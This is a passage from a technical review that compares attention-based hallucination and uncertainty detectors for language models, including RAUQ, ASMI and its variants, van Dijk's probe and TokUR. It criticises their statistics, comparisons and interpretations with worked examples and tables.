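RAUQ is ASMI's main rival among methods that use attention, and it adds less than 1% to the time the model takes to write an answer. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) base it on the observation that, in some heads that normally put a large weight on the previous token, this weight drops when the model writes something false. For example, Llama-3.1-8B was asked what King Henry is holding in a portrait. The correct answer was gloves and a dagger, but the model wrote "falcon", and the weight in one head fell sharply at that word.

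The method works in three steps.

1. In each layer of roughly the middle third of the model, the program selects the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token.
2. It computes a confidence for each token of the answer. The first token's confidence is its probability. For each later token i,

   c_i = αP_i + (1 − α)a_i c_(i−1),

   where P_i is the token's probability, a_i the selected head's weight on the preceding token, and α a setting between 0 and 1, which is 0.2 for base models.
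3. It averages −ln c_i over the answer to get a score for the layer, and takes the highest of the layer scores.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.9 and the previous token had a confidence of 0.9. If the head's weight is 0.8, the token's confidence is 0.18 + 0.576, or about 0.76. If the weight falls to 0.2, the confidence is 0.18 + 0.144, or about 0.32, although the token's probability is the same. Because each confidence depends on the previous one, low confidence in an early token also lowers the confidence of later tokens. The entropy version of RAUQ replaces P_i with how far the distribution's entropy is below its maximum.

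Attention weights contribute little without the token probabilities. On twelve datasets with Llama-3.1-8B, an older method called Attention Score, which uses only attention weights, had an average PRR of 0.069. Vazhentsev and colleagues raised this to 0.144 by ignoring the prompt and selecting heads as RAUQ does. The full RAUQ method, which also uses token probabilities and the formula above, reached 0.413. They compute PRR over only the first half of the rejection curve because, they argue, few users would discard more than half of the answers, so these values cannot be compared with those for ASMI.

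*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) describes a newer passive method. The method measures how far a head's attention weights are from uniform as ln T − H, where T is the number of tokens the head can attend to and H is the entropy of its weights. Averaging this over the answer gives one number per head, or 1,024 numbers for Mistral-7B. A logistic regression, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, combines these numbers into a probability that a new answer is right.

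This probe scored an AUROC of 0.78 with an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Semantic Entropy scored 0.70, but van Dijk took that figure from another paper. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, the probe scored 0.87 using attention during the answer and 0.77 using only attention within the prompt, so it can partly predict errors before the model writes anything, perhaps by detecting hard questions.

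These results don't show whether the probe or ASMI performs better. The probe needs labelled answers for training and ASMI does not, the models are different, and van Dijk judges most answers by string matching and reports AUROC instead of PRR. Kim and colleagues could compare RAUQ with ASMI directly because they ran both on their own answers.

### ASMI on questions with a text

Kim and colleagues compared the three ASMI variants with 17 baselines. The table shows PRR for the variants and four of the baselines. The standard errors are 0.01 to 0.03 on CoQA and SQuAD, and 0.03 to 0.05 on BabiQA.

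| Dataset and model | MSP | Perplexity | Semantic Entropy | RAUQ (entropy) | ASMI | Sem-ASMI | Adapt-ASMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| CoQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| CoQA, Llama-2-7B | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| CoQA, Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
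| SQuAD, Qwen3-4B | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| SQuAD, Qwen3-8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| SQuAD, Llama-2-7B | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD, Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| BabiQA, Qwen3-4B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| BabiQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
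| BabiQA, Llama-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| BabiQA, Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Sem-ASMI beats the best of the three free scores in eight of the twelve settings, but in six of those the lead is only 0.01 or 0.02. The two larger leads, 0.07 on CoQA and 0.10 on BabiQA, are both for Qwen3-4B. So most of the evidence that forty masked runs rank answers much better than the free scores comes from one model. Choosing the best of the three free scores after seeing the results favours them slightly. The worst result is for Llama-2-7B on BabiQA, where masking barely changes the model's predictions.

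Plain ASMI, the most direct measure of fragility, does worse. On CoQA, it beats MSP by 0.01 with Qwen3-4B and is behind MSP with the other three models. The similarity weight in Sem-ASMI adds 0.04 to 0.06 on that dataset. This accounts for 0.06 of Sem-ASMI's 0.07 lead over MSP with Qwen3-4B and all of its lead with the other models. Because the weight also rises with ordinary spread in the predictions, the CoQA results do not clearly show that measuring fragility finds errors.

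Sem-ASMI beats the entropy version of RAUQ on CoQA for all four models. On SQuAD, it does worse for three models and matches RAUQ for Mistral-7B. RAUQ's advantage on SQuAD is large for the little compute it uses, since it needs neither masked runs nor samples.

Kim and colleagues argue that RAUQ's strength comes from entropy, with little from attention, because the entropy version usually beats the probability version. But both versions use attention, so this only shows that entropy works better with attention than probability does. Comparing the entropy version with mean token entropy is more relevant. RAUQ is ahead in all eight CoQA and SQuAD settings, by 0.03 to 0.09, and behind in all four BabiQA settings. Attention therefore seems to help on the two datasets with natural text, although RAUQ also combines its token values differently, which could explain part of the gain.

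### Comparing two scores on the same answers

The standard errors in such a table overstate the uncertainty about which of two methods is better. If a sample contains many hard questions, both methods do worse, and the difference between them may hardly change. A paired comparison accounts for this by computing the difference on the same questions.

The questions are also not independent. The CoQA questions come from only 499 stories, about 16 per story, and a confusing story can cause several errors. Treating each question as separate evidence would make the confidence intervals too narrow. Kim and colleagues therefore use a bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by repeatedly resampling the data, and they resample whole stories or passages rather than single questions. For CoQA, each draw consists of 499 stories chosen at random with replacement, so some stories appear several times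 and others not at all. They compute the PRR of both methods on the questions from those stories and record the difference. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

On CoQA with Qwen3-4B, Adapt-ASMI leads RAUQ's entropy version by 0.056, with a paired interval of 0.035 to 0.076. Treating the two standard errors as independent would give an interval about twice as wide.

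The team chose Semantic Entropy as its main reference before running this test. Sem-ASMI does significantly better than Semantic Entropy in five of the twelve context-based settings and significantly worse in two (SQuAD with Qwen3-8B and BabiQA with Llama-2-7B). In the other five, the interval for the difference includes zero. The paper's statement that Sem-ASMI "ties or beats" Semantic Entropy in ten settings counts those five as ties, but an interval that includes zero does not show that two methods are equally good. For SQuAD with Qwen3-4B, the interval runs from −0.037 to +0.044, so either method could be better by a margin that matters.

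### Choosing the winners after the results are in

Kim and colleagues also compare the best ASMI variant with the best of the 17 baselines in each setting. The ASMI variant does better in eight of the twelve settings, and three of those differences are significant. It does significantly worse in the other four.

| Setting | Best ASMI variant | Best baseline | Difference in PRR (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
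| CoQA, Qwen3-4B | Adapt-ASMI | RAUQ (entropy) | +0.056 (0.035 to 0.076) |
| CoQA, Qwen3-8B | Adapt-ASMI | Semantic Entropy | +0.029 (0.013 to 0.045) |
| BabiQA, Qwen3-8B | ASMI | MSP | +0.037 (0.005 to 0.072) |
| SQuAD, Qwen3-4B | Adapt-ASMI | RAUQ (entropy) | −0.053 (−0.098 to −0.006) |
| SQuAD, Qwen3-8B | Adapt-ASMI | LUQ, a sampling method | −0.098 (−0.138 to −0.059) |
| SQuAD, Llama-2-7B | Adapt-ASMI | RAUQ (entropy) | −0.047 (−0.062 to −0.033) |
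| BabiQA, Llama-2-7B | Adapt-ASMI | MSP | −0.295 (−0.365 to −0.228) |

This comparison picks the best result on each side after the scores are known, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be one that chance has raised. If three methods were equally good and each PRR had an independent standard error of 0.02, the highest would be about 0.017 above the true value on average. With 17 such methods, it would be about 0.036 above. The real effect must be smaller, because the methods share much of their error and many of the baselines score far below the leaders. The comparison probably still puts ASMI at a slight disadvantage, because its best result is picked from three and the baselines' best is picked from 17.

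The comparison can still be generous to ASMI in a particular setting. On BabiQA with Qwen3-8B, the best variant is plain ASMI, which is the weakest in most other settings. The interval for its lead over the baseline starts at 0.005. Adapt-ASMI's PRR is about 0.01 lower, so a user who had chosen it beforehand might not have had a significant win. The bootstrap does not correct for this selection because it takes the chosen pair of methods as given. An experimenter could correct for it by choosing the variant and the baseline on half of the stories and comparing them on the other half.

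The best baseline varies by setting. It is the entropy version of RAUQ in four settings, Semantic Entropy and MSP in three each, and SAR and LUQ in one each. A user has to pick a method before seeing the errors. For that choice, comparing Sem-ASMI with Semantic Entropy across all settings is more useful than comparing it with the best baseline in each.

### The model that left answers blank

Llama-2-7B's results on SQuAD hardly test uncertainty, because 28.5% of its answers contain only whitespace. Its wrong answers average 7.0 tokens and its right answers 12.7, so MSP often gives wrong answers the higher probability just because they are shorter. This explains why MSP's AUROC is only 0.47 here and why perplexity does so much better.

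Kim and colleagues point out that the comparison is still fair, because every method scores the same answers. But much of it measures how well each method detects blank answers, which a program can do perfectly by checking whether there is any text. Sem-ASMI's largest lead over Semantic Entropy in the study, 0.224, comes from this setting.

The overall counts barely change without this setting. Sem-ASMI ties with or beats Semantic Entropy in nine of the remaining eleven settings. The best variant still leads the best baseline in eight, three of them significantly, and is significantly behind in three. Dropping only the blank answers and rescoring the rest would be better than dropping the whole setting, because it would show how the methods rank answers that a user might believe.

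### Withholding the fragile answers

PRR averages over every possible number of rejected answers, whereas a user usually wants to know how many errors remain after applying one rule. Kim and colleagues test a two-step rule on Qwen3-4B. They first keep the half of the answers with the highest sequence probability, then withhold the half of those with the highest Sem-ASMI scores. They compare this second step with withholding the half with the highest entropy.

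Of 1,000 BabiQA answers, the first step keeps 500, of which 80 are wrong. Withholding the more fragile half leaves 250 answers with 14 errors. Withholding half by entropy instead leaves 23 errors, and withholding half at random would leave about 40 errors. However, 184 of the 250 answers withheld for fragility were right.

The table gives the error rates for all three datasets in this experiment, including closed-book TriviaQA.

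| Dataset | Confident half | After withholding by Sem-ASMI | After withholding by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA (closed-book) | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

Kim and colleagues describe this as roughly halving the errors among confident answers. Much of that reduction would happen with any reasonable score, because the rule answers half as many questions. Only the difference from entropy can be credited to Sem-ASMI, which leaves nine fewer errors per 250 answers on both BabiQA and CoQA. How easily chance could produce that difference depends on how many of the remaining errors the two scores share. On BabiQA, a sign test gives p = 0.004 if all 14 errors left by Sem-ASMI are among the 23 left by entropy, and p = 0.19 if the two sets have none in common.

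With so few errors left, mistakes by AlignScore also matter. If it wrongly rejected 2% of correct answers, about five of the 14 remaining BabiQA errors would actually be correct answers. An exact comparison of room names would show which ones are real errors.

The team chose BabiQA for this analysis because Sem-ASMI's lead over MSP was especially large there, relative to the room for improvement. The BabiQA result is therefore likely better than a typical one. CoQA, which the team added as a test on natural text, is the safer guide to typical performance. On SQuAD, the same model showed no gain among confident answers.

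The comparison omits a simpler rule. A user who wants to answer only a quarter of the questions could raise the MSP threshold and keep the 250 answers with the highest sequence probability, without computing a second score. The table does not show how many errors that would leave, but another result suggests the number would be close to the one for entropy. When Kim and colleagues averaged the error rate over all shares of questions answered, MSP and entropy tied at 0.151 on BabiQA and 0.134 on CoQA, while Sem-ASMI had 0.133 and 0.123. Two scores with the same average can still differ at 25%, so the MSP figure there would have to be computed. The error rate for the 250 answers with the lowest Sem-ASMI scores would also have to be computed, to show whether the first step is needed.

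### A selector trained on all the answers

A user with labelled answers can train a model to combine the scores. Kim and colleagues fitted one logistic regression that used MSP and entropy to predict whether an answer was right, and another that also used Sem-ASMI. They tested both on held-out answers and kept questions about the same text together. When the regressions were used to choose which 70%, 80% or 90% of the questions to answer, adding Sem-ASMI made no detectable difference on BabiQA, CoQA or TriviaQA.

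Their explanation is that Sem-ASMI is informative almost entirely for the confident answers. A logistic regression gives each input a single coefficient for all answers. If fragility indicates errors when the sequence probability is high but adds nothing when it is low, that coefficient has to be a compromise between the two cases, and the benefit is lost.

The range of the test is another reason. A selector that answers 70% of 1,000 questions withholds only 300, and most of these will probably come from the half with low sequence probability. It therefore still answers most of the confident half, where the withholding experiment found its gain. The two results are compatible, but they apply to different users. There is no evidence that adding Sem-ASMI helps someone who already computes MSP and entropy and wants to answer most questions.

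An experimenter could test the team's explanation by adding a fourth input to the regression, the product of the sequence probability and the Sem-ASMI score, so that the effect of fragility can grow with confidence. They would then compare the selectors at 25% and 50% of questions answered, as well as at 70% to 90%. A gain at 25% would support the explanation. Without such a gain, the lead over entropy in the withholding experiment would more likely be due to chance or to the particular rule the team used.

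## Telling uncertainty apart from reliance on particular heads

A score can be higher for wrong answers than for right ones without measuring uncertainty. ASMI is high when masking some heads changes the answer. This may be because the model has weak grounds for the answer, or because it has good grounds but relies on only a few heads to use them. Kim and colleagues ran several analyses on their Qwen models to find out what ASMI measures.

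### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a story says that John went to the kitchen and then to the hallway, and the question is where he is now.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Several heads copy "hallway" | Several heads copy "kitchen", his earlier room |
| Fragile | Only one head copies "hallway" | One head copies "kitchen", and "hallway" wins when that head is off |

A measure of uncertainty and a measure of head reliance would both give the stable right answer a low score and the fragile wrong answer a high one. Only the measure of head reliance would give the fragile right answer a high score, because the model finds the correct word but depends on few heads to do so. In the stable wrong answer, several heads support "kitchen", so the model may be wrong without being uncertain. A low score would then describe the model's state correctly but wouldn't warn the user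 about the error.

Published figures for BabiQA show roughly how common each case is. Kim and colleagues split Qwen3-4B's 1,000 answers at the median sequence probability and again at the median Sem-ASMI score. Among the confident answers, 31% of the fragile ones and 10% of the stable ones were wrong. The withholding experiment found 80 errors among the 500 confident answers, which implies approximately these counts:

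| Confident BabiQA answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 320 | 35 |
| Fragile | 100 | 45 |

Wrong answers were fragile more than twice as often as right ones (about 56% versus about 24%), so fragility is related to errors. But 69% of the fragile answers were right, and nearly half of the confident errors were stable.

Error rates for fragile and stable answers differed by 21 points on BabiQA and 12 on CoQA. On closed-book TriviaQA, where the team expected the method to fail, they differed by 28 points. A large difference therefore does not show that the method detects what it was designed to detect. Fragile answers may simply be less confident than stable ones, even within the confident half.

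### What the score adds to confidence

Mutual information depends on confidence by construction. For two candidate tokens and small changes between runs,

MI ≈ ½ p(1 − p)V,

where p is the average probability of one token, and V is the variance across runs of the gap between the model's scores for the two tokens. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.0475 when p is 0.95. The same movement in the scores thus produces about five times as much MI at an undecided token as at a confident one. On CoQA, the rank correlation between MI and the ordinary entropy of a token is about 0.9.

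Kim and colleagues therefore tested whether the Sem-ASMI score still predicts errors after removing what confidence already explains. They fit a regression that predicts an answer's Sem-ASMI score from its sequence probability and entropy, then subtract the prediction from the actual score. If the regression predicts 0.02 for an answer that scores 0.05, the residual is 0.03. Each prediction is "out of fold", meaning that it comes from a regression fitted on other answers. If wrong answers tend to have higher residuals than right ones, Sem-ASMI contains information that sequence probability and entropy lack.

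| Model and dataset | AUROC of the residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, BabiQA | 0.589 (0.547 to 0.627) |
| Qwen3-4B, CoQA | 0.549 (0.501 to 0.595) |
| Qwen3-4B, SQuAD, one set of masks | 0.550 (0.516 to 0.584) |
| Qwen3-4B, SQuAD, another set | 0.501 (0.466 to 0.535) |
| Qwen3-4B, TriviaQA | 0.495 (0.465 to 0.524) |
| Qwen3-8B, BabiQA | 0.603 (0.558 to 0.641) |
| Qwen3-8B, CoQA | 0.517 (0.472 to 0.560) |
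| Qwen3-8B, SQuAD | 0.543 (0.504 to 0.586) |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.511 (0.475 to 0.547) |

On TriviaQA, the residual is at chance for both models, so confidence and entropy account for the 28-point difference. On the context-based sets, the paper's count of combinations above chance is five of six, using the more favourable SQuAD result for Qwen3-4B. With the other set of masks, the count would be four, and the interval for one of these, CoQA with Qwen3-4B, starts at 0.501.

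The effects are also small. Adding Sem-ASMI to a model that already used sequence probability and entropy raised the AUROC for detecting errors by at most 0.020.

The two SQuAD results differ only in the random masks. They can disagree even though the two sets of scores are nearly the same, because subtracting the predictable part of the score does not remove the random error from the masks. Suppose this error makes up 5% of the score's variance, and confidence and entropy explain 80%. The error then makes up a quarter of the remaining variance. An experimenter running this test should use several times as many masked runs as the ranking requires.

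A linear regression may also fail to remove all of the information about confidence, because the formula above is nonlinear in p and the weight in Sem-ASMI adds another nonlinearity. A stricter test would compare right and wrong answers that have almost the same sequence probability and entropy. Plain ASMI avoids the nonlinearity of the weight, and its residual scored higher than Sem-ASMI's for Qwen3-8B on BabiQA, at 0.687 compared with 0.603. The plain ASMI residual was borderline for Qwen3-4B on CoQA.

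Kim and colleagues also tested whether averaging the masked runs explains the improvement. The entropy of the averaged prediction ranks answers almost exactly as ordinary entropy does, with correlations of 0.967 to 0.995, so averaging alone adds little. Sem-ASMI beat this averaged entropy by 0.046 PRR on BabiQA and 0.093 on CoQA, but plain ASMI did not clearly beat it on either dataset.

The score also does not find a class of errors that entropy cannot find. When both flagged the same number of BabiQA answers, the score alone caught about as many errors as entropy alone (p = 0.26). Within the confident half, the score's link with errors also disappears for single tokens, with an AUROC near 0.5. This comparison is imprecise because the labels apply to whole answers, so harmless tokens in a wrong answer count as wrong. Still, there is no evidence yet that the fragile token is the one that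 contains the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues did not run a residual test on TokUR, which adds noise to the query and key weights, but one of their additional comparisons serves a similar purpose. It includes each solution's total log-probability, which ranks solutions exactly as sequence probability does, and the solution's length alone. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong solutions.

| Model and score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
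|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, disagreement under noise | 0.797 | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, sequence probability | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.826 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, length alone | 0.763 | 0.657 | 0.787 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, disagreement under noise | 0.829 | 0.783 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sequence probability | 0.814 | 0.800 | 0.846 |

Disagreement beats sequence probability by at most 0.015 and does worse on GSM8K. For the smaller model, length alone does nearly as well on the two harder sets. This supports the earlier suspicion that most of TokUR's lead on those sets comes from summing token values instead of averaging them. A residual test that also controlled for length would show whether the noise adds any information of its own.

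Even if fragility clearly predicted errors beyond what confidence predicts, this wouldn't settle whether it measures uncertainty or reliance on particular heads. A story with many movements may make the model both rely on fewer heads and err more often. Fragility would then predict errors even though relying on fewer heads didn't cause them.

### How many heads an answer depends on

The original idea behind ASMI is that a fragile answer depends on one attention path among many. Kim and colleagues examined this by estimating how much each head matters for each token. They define the criticality of head h as

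(average divergence in runs that mask h) − (average divergence in runs that keep h),

where the divergence is the distance of a run's prediction from the average prediction. If runs without head 7 diverge by 0.30 on average and runs with it by 0.05, head 7 has a criticality of 0.25. They used 300 masked runs instead of 40 for this, on the first 500 questions of each dataset.

To measure concentration, they set negative criticalities to zero and divide the others by their total, which gives each head a share w. The effective number of heads is then 1/Σw². It equals 10 if ten heads have equal shares and 1 if a single head has the entire total. If one head has half of the total and ten others have 5% each, it is 3.6.

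| Dataset | Effective heads, high-MI tokens | Correlation of MI with concentration | Correlation of entropy with concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 9.7 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| SQuAD | 9.1 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| BabiQA | 9.6 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| TriviaQA (closed-book) | 9.6 | −0.10 | −0.19 |

Noise alone could produce a count of about ten effective heads out of 32, so the count is hard to interpret, even though it is far from a single path. If no head mattered and the 32 estimates were normally distributed around zero, about 16 would be positive by chance, and the formula would give 16 × 2/π, or about ten.

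To correct for this noise, Kim and colleagues shuffle each token's divergences among the masks 1,000 times, which breaks any real link between heads and predictions. They then measure how far the observed concentration lies above the shuffled values. The correlations in the table use this corrected measure. The positive correlations mean that tokens with more disagreement tend to depend on fewer heads, as the fragility account predicts, but a correlation of 0.14 explains only about 2% of the variation in ranks.

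MI should track head structure better than entropy, because MI is the average of the same divergences that produce the criticalities. More importantly, these correlations show a weak link between disagreement and concentration, but they don't take into account whether answers are correct, so they can't show whether concentrated answers are wrong more often. Kim and colleagues could test this directly by using concentration to predict errors while holding confidence and entropy constant.

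The results at different depths suggest that concentration and errors don't always go together. On CoQA, the correlation between MI and concentration rises from 0.09 at the usual layer to 0.44 four layers from the top. If MI detected errors well because it reflected reliance on a few heads, it should work better at that higher layer. But plain ASMI's PRR for Qwen3-4B on CoQA falls from 0.46 at 60% depth to 0.29 at 90%, which is about four layers from the top.

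Van Dijk similarly concludes, from tests of a passive detector, that many correlated heads carry the signal. He removed up to 50 of the most influential heads from the inputs of his attention-based probe, and its AUROC on TriviaQA did not fall. But he left the model itself intact, so the result does not show that the model could give the same answers without those heads.

### Removing the heads that matter most

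Criticality is an estimate from random masks, so Kim and colleagues checked it with a direct intervention. On each dataset they took the 200 tokens with the highest MI and the 200 with the lowest, masked each token's most critical heads, and recorded whether the model's top prediction changed. The table shows how often it changed for the high-MI tokens.

| Heads masked | CoQA | SQuAD | BabiQA | TriviaQA (closed-book) |
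|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 14% | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 33% | 19% | 32% | 35% |
| 8 | 43% | 25% | 42% | 63% |
| 16 | 43% | 25% | 31% | 61% |

The top prediction for low-MI tokens changed at most 1% of the time, however many heads were masked. This shows that the disagreement comes from identifiable heads and that the random masks found some of them. A prediction rarely depends on one head alone, since removing the single most critical head left the top prediction unchanged for at least three quarters of even the most fragile tokens.

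We can learn little about uncertainty from this experiment, because the way it selects tokens and heads nearly guarantees the result. A token has high MI only if its prediction changed when the program masked heads in this layer, and a head counts as critical only if masking it coincided with those changes. Masking the same heads again should therefore change the predictions for these tokens more often than for tokens whose predictions never changed. Masking the same number of random heads at the same high-MI tokens would show how much the choice of heads matters.

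TriviaQA provides stronger evidence against reading these changes as uncertainty. With two or more heads masked, predictions changed more often on TriviaQA than on any other dataset, but there the score adds nothing to confidence. Kim and colleagues conclude that fragility is strongest in closed-book recall but isn't linked to errors there. This fits their expectation that masking would disturb the recall of well-learned facts and bad guesses alike.

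The experiment would be more informative if it separated high-MI tokens in right answers from those in wrong answers. If both changed equally often, the probe would be measuring only reliance on particular heads. What the tokens changed to would also matter, because in the example above, changing "kitchen" to "hallway" corrects the answer, while the reverse change makes a correct answer wrong.

### When the rest of the model compensates

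The measured effect of masking a head includes how later layers respond to its absence. Suppose one head raises the score of "hallway" by 4, and a later head copies the same word only if it is not already in the residual stream. Masking the earlier head makes the later one add 3, so the score falls by only 1. Researchers call this self-repair. The answer looks stable, although only one head supplied the word in the unmasked run.

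Part of the compensation can happen without any head changing its behaviour. Most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each component and before the final prediction, as Liang and colleagues describe. For example, a vector made of two perpendicular parts with lengths 3 and 4 has a total length of 5. Rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces the second part to 0.8. If masking removes the first part, rescaling gives the second part a length of 1, so its contribution is a quarter larger than before.

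Whether compensation by later heads distorts the score depends on how the score is used. If a user wants to know whether an answer survives damage to some heads, compensation should count as real support. But it misleads anyone who reads a low score as evidence that many heads found the answer independently. It can also hide errors, because later heads could restore a wrong word as readily as a right one.

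An experimenter can measure compensation by masking the same head in two runs. In the first, the experimenter freezes every later component at its output from the unmasked model, so masking removes only the head's direct contribution. In the second, the later components respond normally. In the example, the score of "hallway" falls by 4 in the first run and by 1 in the second, so compensation offsets 3 of the 4 points. ASMI uses only the second kind of run.

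Compensation also differs from ordinary redundancy, where two heads both copy "hallway" in the undisturbed run. In both cases, masking either head alone would change little. Comparing the second head's output in the masked and unmasked runs would tell the cases apart, because a redundant head already copies "hallway" before the first is masked.

On BabiQA, masking eight heads changed the prediction for 42% of tokens, but masking sixteen changed it for only 31%. If every head supported the original answer, masking more of them should not restore it. Some of the additional heads may have supported a rival word, so that masking them brought the original answer back.

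### Changes for the better and for the worse

Some heads push a model away from a correct answer. Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, studied what happens when a user asks Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it is sure. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the sentence answers. After the model answered correctly, they asked it to confirm its answer with "yes" or "no". It confirmed the answer in only 67.5% of 400 cases.

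They then looked for heads that attended most strongly to "yes" or "no" when the model wrongly withdrew an answer, and masked the top ones.

| Heads masked | Correct answers the model confirmed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% |
| 5 | 82.5% |
| 10 | 78.0% |
| 15 | 72.8% |
| 20 | 54.0% |

Masking five heads removed almost half of the unwanted withdrawals, but masking twenty made the model worse than it was with no masking. Heads that specialise in retrieving text from the input were not responsible, since masking up to 30 of the top ones lowered the share of confirmed answers about as much as masking random heads did.

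Masking might simply make the model more likely to answer "yes". To check this, Singha Roy and colleagues put invented wrong answers into the conversation. The model rejected all of them both with and without masking, so this test could only have detected a strong bias. In further tests on five ordinary question sets, masking slightly raised the share of wrong answers the model confirmed. On the hardest set, MathQA, it also lowered the share of right answers the model confirmed. Some of the gain may therefore come from a general tendency to agree. The 400 cases also contain only five different hidden sentences, so they are much weaker evidence than 400 independent questions would be.

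The study matters for ASMI because it shows that sensitivity to a head can have opposite meanings. If some masked runs remove a harmful head, those runs give the right answer and the others give the wrong one. If some runs remove a helpful head, the pattern is reversed. Mutual information is the same in both cases because it measures only how much the runs disagree.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares the size and direction of such effects, but it perturbs words in the question instead of heads. The models in the paper choose between two people who share some attributes, such as an award. For each keyword, the paper measures the model's preference for the wrong person over the right one before and after replacing the keyword's embedding with an average embedding. The signed effect is positive if the keyword favoured the wrong person and negative if it favoured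 the right one. The unsigned effect is the absolute value of the signed effect.

The average unsigned effect was 0.453 in 454 wrong answers and 0.500 in 612 right ones, and it was larger in right answers for all five types of attribute. A detector that assumed sensitive answers are wrong would therefore have had little success. The direction of the effects was more informative, since two keywords in the same question favoured opposite people in 19.3% of pairs when the answer was wrong and 13.7% when it was right.

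Tong and colleagues use this in a detector that removes the most influential keyword and checks how the model's preference changes. When the original answer is wrong, the model often switches to the correct person, whereas right answers more often become ambiguous. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions where a separate check had shown that the model knew the relevant facts. This figure applies to choices between two known candidates and may not carry over to open questions.

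If head masking behaves in the same way, mutual information may rank some answers in the wrong order. Suppose 36 of 40 masked runs assign probability 1 to "bedroom" and the other four assign probability 1 to "garden". The MI is 0.33 nats, and it rises to 0.46 if those four runs instead give four different rooms. Yet when the four runs agree, it looks more like masking has recovered a correct answer that was being suppressed, while scattered answers look more like damage from masking. Alongside the MI, an experimenter could record how much masking lowers the probability of the original answer and how often the runs that change the answer agree on a replacement.

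### The dispute over what disagreement means

Researchers who use the same formula disagree about what it measures. Zhang and colleagues interpret the mutual information in TokUR as epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model's parameters that more data could reduce. They contrast it with the uncertainty in answering a request to name a city in the UK, where many answers are correct and the model's prediction should stay spread out however much data it has seen. Hossain and colleagues likewise say that repeated runs with dropout mainly capture epistemic uncertainty, although their method applies dropout to the embeddings, attention layers and feed-forward layers at once.

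Kim and colleagues decline this interpretation and claim only that ASMI measures disagreement. They cite Wimmer and colleagues (2023), who raised formal objections to using entropy and mutual information to split uncertainty.

The split can behave oddly by assigning more uncertainty about the parameters when fewer probabilities are plausible. Suppose the next word is either "hallway" or "bathroom", and every probability of "hallway" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The averaged prediction gives each word a probability of 0.5 and has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The separate predictions have an average entropy of 0.5 nats, so the MI, which measures uncertainty about the parameters, is 0.19 nats. If only 0 and 1 are plausible, and equally so, the MI rises to 0.69 nats.

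Liang and colleagues point out that separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty requires a distribution over the model's parameters, and that this distribution can't be approximated in the usual way for large language models because they have too many parameters, which are often inaccessible. They add that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the setting. For example, two classes may overlap when a model is given only one feature, which makes the uncertainty look irreducible, but become separable when it is given a second.

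In TokUR, the spread comes from the noise strength, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.1. The average uncertainty score on GSM8K rose steadily with the noise strength, and sharply above about 0.2. Uncertainty about the parameters cannot depend on a setting that somebody chooses after training, so the score's absolute value cannot measure it, although the ranking of answers may still be useful.

Head masking has even less claim to represent a distribution over parameters, so disagreement is the more defensible description of what ASMI measures.

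How a user should respond to a high score depends on what the score reflects. If it reflects missing knowledge, further training on relevant examples should lower it. If it reflects reliance on one head, more training might leave it unchanged or even raise it, as the model learns to rely more on its best head. An experimenter could test this by fine-tuning a model on more BabiQA-style stories and checking whether the scores fall as accuracy rises.

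### Perturbing the rest of the layer

The remaining possibility is that the score is not specific to attention. Kim and colleagues say their hypothesis would fail if the signal survived in closed-book questions, or if equally strong perturbations of non-attention parts of the same layer reproduced it. They tested the first condition with TriviaQA but report no experiment on the second.

The reason such an experiment is needed follows from the approximation for MI given earlier. For small changes, the variance V of the gap between two tokens' scores is

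V = gᵀΣg.

Here Σ describes the changes that the perturbation makes to the residual stream, and the gradient g describes how sensitive the gap is to those changes. Only Σ depends on whether the experimenter masks heads or disturbs the feed-forward part. If wrong answers differ only in having larger gradients, the experimenter could also detect them by adding random noise after the layer, so attention would have no special role.

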